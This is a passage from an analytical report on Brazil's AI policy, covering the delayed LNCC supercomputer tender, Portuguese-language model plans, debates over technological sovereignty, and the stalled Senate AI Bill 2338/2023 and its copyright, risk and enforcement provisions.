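Brazil has not yet bought the supercomputer. The foundation handling the purchase for the LNCC postponed the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November, then suspended the process on 29 October, according to Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*. Once the foundation publishes revised terms, bidders will have 35 working days to respond, so it will almost certainly choose a supplier in 2027. The winner may then take up to 520 days to deliver. Delivery in late 2028 could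 still meet the original five-year deadline, but would leave little room for another delay.

The tender documents were inconsistent. Officials had given technical quality 70 percent of the score and price 30 percent. They then cut price to 10 percent and gave the other 20 to production in Brazil, but left formulas with the old weighting in the text (Queiroz, 2026, *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*). One document required the supplier to guarantee 10 percent of the contract's value and another only 5 percent, a difference of about R$48 million. Officials can fix these drafting problems, and the funding agreement runs until August 2030. Lula's re-election removed the risk that a Flávio Bolsonaro government would drop the project.

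A second project will cost more and may start sooner. The national research and education network, RNP, plans to build supercomputing infrastructure in Rio de Janeiro with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. The government puts public investment at R$1.276 billion over five years and expects operations to begin in July 2027. Together, the two projects come to about R$2.2 billion, the figure that Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador* gives for the August package. That is roughly a tenth of the AI Plan's headline total.

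### Language models in Portuguese

Large language models learn mostly from English text, which can make them less reliable on Brazilian law, idiom or public services. Action 9 sets aside R$1.1 billion in grants, loans and private money to address this. Researchers would first assemble and check Brazilian datasets, then use them to train foundation models, general-purpose models that others can adapt. The government set a 12-month deadline for producing a robust foundation model.

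Two years later, officials still described a national model as a future project, now to be developed through the partnership with Huawei and iFlytek. Brazilian companies had already built models in Portuguese. The council's document mentions Maritaca AI's chatbot, which works in Portuguese and Spanish, and NeuralMind's Portuguese language model, BERTimbau. It is far from clear that R$1.1 billion will produce a model that people prefer to ChatGPT, which also works in Portuguese.

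### What the government has delivered

Nobody outside the government can say how much of the R$23 billion it has spent. In December 2025 a review for the Senate's science committee, Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), found no public dashboard linking spending to targets and results. The government also had not published a year-by-year list of the policy's budget lines, with the amounts authorised and spent. The funding agreement for the Macaíba supercomputer provides R$960 million, but the first payment to a supplier is due only when the contract is signed.

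Some smaller projects have gone better. The ministry aimed to set up four AI research institutes and selected eight, according to Valadares. It certified CESAR, an institution in Recife, as a national supercomputing centre on 1 December 2026, according to *MCTI certifica CESAR como Centro Nacional de Supercomputação* (Moraes, 2026). Certification adds CESAR to the national network of such centres but does not in itself provide a new machine.

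The Senate review judged the AI Plan together with the 2021 strategy on nine criteria. It rated eight as partly met and one, risk management, as insufficient. Its rapporteur, Senator Marcos Pontes, belongs to the opposition, but he was science minister when the previous government adopted the 2021 strategy, so some of the criticism applies to his own work.

The July 2024 version has plenty of quantified targets and dates, so Pontes's complaint that the policy lacks them is too sweeping. His complaint about measurement is stronger, because without a baseline an official can count 500 subsidised projects in 2028 and still not know whether Brazilian industry has become more productive. Pontes also found that no document makes clear who is accountable for the results, and that the state has too few specialists to carry out the policy nationally. The council had promised regular progress reports,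 but he found no reference to any.

### How much independence does this buy?

Santos defends the supercomputer on grounds of sovereignty. She says 60 percent of Brazil's processing takes place abroad and Brazil will now be able to do it at home. Queiroz objects that installing a computer in Brazil, or even assembling it there, does not give Brazilians control of the technology inside. The points for domestic production go to firms that carry out certain manufacturing steps in the country. The accelerators, the specialised chips that perform most of the computation in training a model, may still be foreign designs under foreign control. The supplier must also offer some computing capacity before the main machine is ready, but the tender does not clearly require that capacity to be in Brazil.

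Brazil is still far from having its own chips. In 2024 the council wanted partnerships to develop accelerators within 24 months, but the project the government described in August 2026 has a horizon of 10 to 15 years. The Eldorado Institute in Campinas will lead it with partners in Barcelona, using RISC-V, an open standard for processor design. This means Brazil won't have to pay for a proprietary standard, but it would still need a foreign factory to make advanced chips.

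Progress on cloud services has been slow too. The AI Plan assigned R$1 billion to the sovereign cloud, through the state companies Serpro and Dataprev. In August 2026 the public management ministry, Serpro, BNDES and the industrial development agency signed an agreement to design a Brazilian alternative to the big foreign providers, which suggests that much of the work remains to be done. Meanwhile, the AI Plan's immediate-impact list includes R$1.8 million for programmers at Caixa, a state bank, to use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary.

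The government reasonably replies that the supercomputer tender requires technology transfer, research and local suppliers, and it expects to train 5,000 Brazilians in five years. The supplier must also help develop a Brazilian "software stack", the layers of programs that a model needs to run. No country makes everything that AI requires, so complete independence is an unfair test. A computer on Brazilian soil gives the LNCC control over who uses it and where the data go, and a foreign company cannot shut it down as easily as it could close a cloud account.

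That reply supports Santos's claim of less dependence, but not the stronger claim in the IIA-LNCC notice about avoiding dependence on foreign technologies. Brazil would still need foreign firms for spare parts and the next generation of chips. The partnership with Huawei and iFlytek may help by giving Brazil a second source if Washington restricts exports, but it replaces some dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones.

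### Projects with other developing countries

The AI Plan funds cooperation with other developing countries. Action 6 provides R$50 million to share Brazil's AI infrastructure with these countries, especially those in Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa. It would expand the capacity of two regional networks and support 30 joint projects by 2028. Action 13 provides R$100 million for 100 joint research projects with the same regions by the same year. Unlike the G20's language on capacity building, both actions specify a funding source (FNDCT grants), an amount and a deadline.

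The two actions are small, though, at 0.65 percent of the plan, or a little over R$1 million per project. The money is for joint work with Brazilians, so some of it will presumably stay in Brazil. The offer to share infrastructure also depends on Brazil having some to spare. Until the new machines arrive, a researcher in Mozambique would have to compete with Brazilian scientists for time on the existing ones. A good Portuguese-language model might do more for Mozambique and Angola than either action, but the government has designed that project around Brazilian data and needs.

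## Senate Bill 2338/2023: what it would require and why it has stalled

The bill would be Brazil's first general law on artificial intelligence. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, three weeks after the G20 leaders met in Rio, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has yet to vote on it. The bill takes the risk-based approach that ministers endorsed in Maceió and would ban the most harmful uses.

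### What the bill covers and who would enforce it

The bill applies to companies and public bodies that develop, distribute or deploy AI systems. It exempts scientific research, systems that serve only national defence, and individuals' private, non-commercial use.

The bill would ban uses it classes as "excessive risk", including systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to harm them, state scoring of citizens by their social behaviour, and tools for making child sexual abuse material. Police could use real-time facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding missing people. Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil* also mentions a ban on autonomous weapons. That ban may have little effect, because the bill's defence exemption would cover most such weapons.

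High-risk uses would stay legal but carry extra duties. These uses include medical diagnosis, hiring, access to education and essential services, emergency response and border control. Regulators could add to the list if they gave reasons. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur (the member who drafts the text for the vote), argued that a closed list would give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky products were not on it, according to the committee minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024).

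The National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), a network of public bodies coordinated by Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD), would enforce the law. Existing regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors, and the ANPD would cover activities that have no regulator, a role that a legal opinion from Data Privacy Brasil (2025) calls "residual regulator". A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to 2 percent of its revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million (about €8.5 million) per violation.

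### How the bill would treat a medical tool

A company selling hospitals a tool that flags possible tumours on mammograms would first need to work out that the tool is high-risk. The 2023 draft, reproduced in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), obliged every developer to make and record this preliminary assessment before launch. The Senate made it a recommended practice instead. A company that skipped the assessment would still have all the duties of a high-risk developer if its product was high-risk, but the regulator might find no record of why other companies had decided that their products were not.

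Because the tool is high-risk, the company or the hospital, depending on their roles, would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, identifying the risks to people's fundamental rights and explaining how to reduce them. One risk is that a model trained mostly on scans from private clinics will miss more tumours in poorer women. The company would also have to test the tool for reliability and bias, document how it works and make human oversight possible.

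The patient would have a right to know, free of charge and in language she can understand, that AI is involved. This right would apply at every level of risk, as would the rights to privacy and to protection from unlawful discrimination. Because the tool is high-risk, she could also ask for an explanation, contest the result and request human review. The 2023 draft did not limit these additional rights to high-risk systems.

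If the tool began missing tumours after a software update, the company would have to report this as a serious incident. The health regulator, Anvisa, would be the natural supervisor. A harmed patient could also sue, under one of the liability regimes that Dannemann's *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence bill by the Brazilian Senate* (2024) lists among the bill's main points.

If the hospital later used the same tool to predict which patients will cost the most to treat, it could take on some of the developer's duties, because Gomes rejected amendments that would have disregarded a change of purpose alone. He reasoned that a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. The AI Plan's diagnostic projects in public hospitals would face the same rules.

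### General-purpose models and copyright

The mammogram company might build its tool on a general-purpose model from a larger firm. The bill reserves its main duties for general-purpose and generative systems with "systemic risk", which it defines as potential harm with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. Developers of these systems would have to supply clear technical documentation and instructions so that companies further down the supply chain understand the systems. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so regulators would have to decide which models qualify.

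Articles 62 to 66 deal with copyrighted training material. *Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026) reprints them in full. A developer would have to publish a summary of the protected works it used, though it could keep trade secrets. Rights holders could forbid the use of their work. A commercial developer that used protected works would have to pay a price that reflected its size and how far the AI's output competes with the originals. Rights holders could bargain alone or collectively, or charge nothing.

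Universities, museums, libraries and similar bodies could mine copyrighted works without paying, as long as they had lawful access, had no commercial purpose and took only what they needed. Institutions with ties to a for-profit AI supplier would not qualify, so lawyers could argue about whether the exemption covers the Portuguese-language model the government wants to develop with Huawei and iFlytek.

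Only rights holders who live in Brazil, or in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection, could claim payment. An American AI company would have to pay Brazilian novelists, but American novelists would probably get nothing because the United States has no equivalent right.

### What the Senate changed to win votes

The Chamber had already passed a less demanding bill, PL 21/2020, in 2021, which mostly set out principles and guidelines. The Senate preferred to start again and in 2022 appointed a commission of jurists, whose draft Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced as Bill 2338 in May 2023. *The Artificial Intelligence legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) acknowledges that Data Privacy Brasil helped with the draft, so the organization has a stake in the bill's success. When the Senate passed Bill 2338, it shelved PL 21/2020, so deputies must now decide whether to accept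 a much more demanding law than the one they chose in 2021.

Senators proposed 198 amendments in committee. Gomes, who belongs to Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, needed support from both Lula's allies and the opposition. Brasil de Fato reported that a deal between the two sides let the committee approve the bill on 5 December 2024 by symbolic vote, which does not record how each senator voted.

The main concession was on social media. An earlier version had listed the algorithms that internet services use to select and recommend content as high-risk. Gomes removed them, saying the wording was too generic and could affect freedom of expression. He also deleted an article on generative AI and the integrity of information, and stopped regulators from using risks to information integrity or the democratic process as grounds for adding new high-risk uses. This last change may make it much harder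 for the SIA to put recommendation algorithms back on the list later.

Google and Meta, which had resisted the bill, gained most from these changes. Meta would otherwise have had to assess how its feeds affect users' rights. Opposition senators could tell voters that they had prevented censorship. Digital rights groups and some of Lula's allies lost. Humberto Costa, a Workers' Party senator, had tried to save or rework the provision, and his colleague Rogério Carvalho proposed a narrower one for services that minors use, but Gomes rejected both.

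A critique in Brasil de Fato, written before the final deal, accused the government of helping to dismantle the bill while Lula promoted AI governance at the G20. The contrast with his speeches about technology firms is awkward, but the government may have had to choose between this bill and none, and the compromise won a very broad majority. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record, shows that only four senators registered their opposition in the final vote. The Workers' Party and the Liberal Party had each asked for a separate vote on an amendment, but senators withdrew all such requests.

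Artists kept the copyright chapter, though Gomes adjusted it to balance their interests against those of developers. Workers gained less. The bill encourages training programmes, but Gomes rejected stronger labour amendments, arguing that the text already offered minimum guarantees and that the government should develop the policy. He also left the regulation of "interactive AI" to future studies, although chatbots are the form of AI that most Brazilians use.

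### Is it a copy of the European law?

Critics often say that the bill copies the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Both ban some uses, list others as high-risk, and set extra duties for the most consequential general-purpose models, but they differ more in the details.

| Subject | AI bill, as the Senate passed it | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Main duties only for systems with systemic risk, which the bill defines by their effect on rights | Basic duties for most models, and more for those with systemic risk, which the law presumes above a set amount of training computation |
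| Copyrighted training material | Summary of works used, right to refuse, and payment | Summary of training content and a policy for respecting refusals, but no duty to pay |
| Highest fine | 2 percent of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million (about €8.5 million) per violation | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Brazilian bill has tougher copyright rules than the European law but much lower maximum fines. A fine at the R$50 million ceiling would matter to a hospital supplier in São Paulo, but Google could pay it easily.

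The bill's defenders say it adapts the EU's model to a very unequal country. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, argued in its *Nota Técnica Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) that Brazil needs regulation to stop AI from perpetuating structural discrimination and racist and colonial perspectives. The best evidence of adaptation is the rule on indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a particular group. For example, a recruitment system that doesn't use race might still exclude mostly Black candidates by rejecting applicants from certain postcodes. The definition in the 2023 draft closely follows the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has constitutional status in Brazil. The Senate kept the right to have such biases corrected and applied it to every AI system, whatever its risk. The EU's law has no general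 right of this kind and leaves most discrimination claims to existing equality law.

The bill can still fairly be called a European design with some important Brazilian additions. It often mentions "vulnerable groups" without defining them. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposes a definition that covers racial and economic disadvantage, but cites the EU law as its inspiration. A right against biased decisions also does little for someone who loses a job to automation, because that loss need not involve bias.

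### What the two sides want from the Chamber

Copyright has caused one of the sharpest disputes. In an April 2024 letter (Pro-Música Brasil, 2024), creative industry groups and the national bar association asked senators to protect the rights of artists, academics and journalists. The Culture Ministry, which supports them, warned in a presentation to the Câmara dos Deputados that dropping the bill's copyright chapter would burden companies and make it unviable to develop AI in Brazil. Its reasoning seems to be that existing law requires an author's express permission in advance, so the chapter would replace millions of individual permissions with a right to refuse and a duty to pay. The ministry also wants a right to payment that creators cannot sign away.

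Instituto Millenium, a free-market think tank, told the Câmara dos Deputados that paying for the works used in training would make AI more expensive to develop in Brazil. The institute would let any company mine works unless the author had objected in a machine-readable form. A director of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio also told the Câmara that companies could train their models in other countries, pay nothing, and leave Brazil without competitive models of its own. A multinational can train abroad much more easily than a Brazilian start-up can. Brazil could apply its copyright rules to every model on sale in the country, wherever it was trained, but it would then have to enforce them against foreign firms.

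The choice of regulator is also in dispute. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, supports the ANPD as coordinator and favours leaving each sector to its own regulator. A sceptical presentation to the Câmara dos Deputados objected that the ANPD's expertise is in personal data, which most uses of AI do not involve. Predicting crop yields from satellite images, for example, does not involve personal data. The presentation proposed that ministries regulate the sectors that have no agency, once they have trained their staff. The ANPD would also need more people, and the AI Plan's small regulation budget does not pay for them.

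FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, says that the lack of a specific AI framework creates legal uncertainty for companies. But a business column in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) warned that the Senate's text might reduce predictability rather than provide it as promised. Brasil de Fato reported that the National Confederation of Industry resisted the bill in the Senate alongside Google and Meta. Delay also creates problems for start-ups. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that companies had no general law to follow but still had to comply immediately with the electoral court's strict rules.

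Digital rights groups regard the Senate's text as a minimum, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). Data Privacy Brasil wants people to be able to stop companies from training AI on their personal data. It says that X, LinkedIn and Meta have used such data by default and that the existing right to object has had little effect. It also wants compulsory labels on AI-altered content and due process in the use of military systems.

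### Why the bill has stalled

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber in March 2025. In May the Chamber set up a special committee, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the centre-right Progressistas party as rapporteur. The committee did not vote in early 2026 as planned. Speaker Hugo Motta then said he would work for a committee vote by 9 June and a full Chamber vote by the end of that month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026).

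On 9 June Motta postponed the vote, saying that Ribeiro was still writing his text and that the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Consulting the Senate was a practical concern as well as an excuse for delay. If deputies amend the bill, it returns to the Senate, which can accept or reject their changes before the text goes to Lula. By July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections.

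Ribeiro's text might change the bill's copyright section. In July Gandelman, who chairs the copyright committee of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, warned that the Chamber was discussing whether to remove some or all of it. Ribeiro ruled out adding tax incentives for data centres but wanted Congress to prioritise a separate bill on them, according to Sobreira's *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (2026).

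The government has proposed the regulatory system (SIA) in a separate bill, which Jornal Empresas e Negócios describes as complementary to the AI bill. It probably did so because, under the constitution, only the president can propose laws that create federal bodies or give them new functions. If Congress passed the AI bill alone, someone could challenge the SIA in court. The separate bill protects the regulator against that risk, but opponents can delay that bill too.

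As of 1 October 2026, the date of its last confirmed status, the AI bill was still in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

The elections do not seem to explain the whole delay, because another bill was also delayed after they were over. On 17 November Motta postponed a vote on PL 4675/2025, the government's proposal to give the competition authority, Cade, more power over large digital platforms. *Sem consenso, votação do PL das big techs é adiada na Câmara* (Oliveira and Feitosa, 2026) reports that he cited a lack of consensus. The rapporteur had already weakened the text and added a statement that Cade cannot moderate content, according to Bahia Notícias' *Motta adiou a votação de projeto do governo que prevê a regulação*. That concession resembles the bargain over social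 media in the AI bill, but this time it did not secure a vote.

The United States has also used trade measures to put pressure on Brazil over its digital rules. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, partly over the treatment of American social media companies. The US Trade Representative opened an investigation that covered digital trade and electronic payments. It is unclear whether this affected the AI bill. The American complaints were mainly about platforms and payments, and the reasons Motta gave in June were domestic. If the US government did object to the bill, the copyright chapter would be an obvious target, because American companies would have to pay and most American authors would not benefit.

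A new Congress takes office in February 2027. Under its rules, the Chamber normally shelves unfinished bills at the end of a legislative term but spares those that came from the Senate, so the AI bill should survive. But the new deputies may want their own committee and rapporteur, and could reopen any of the compromises that got the bill through the Senate.
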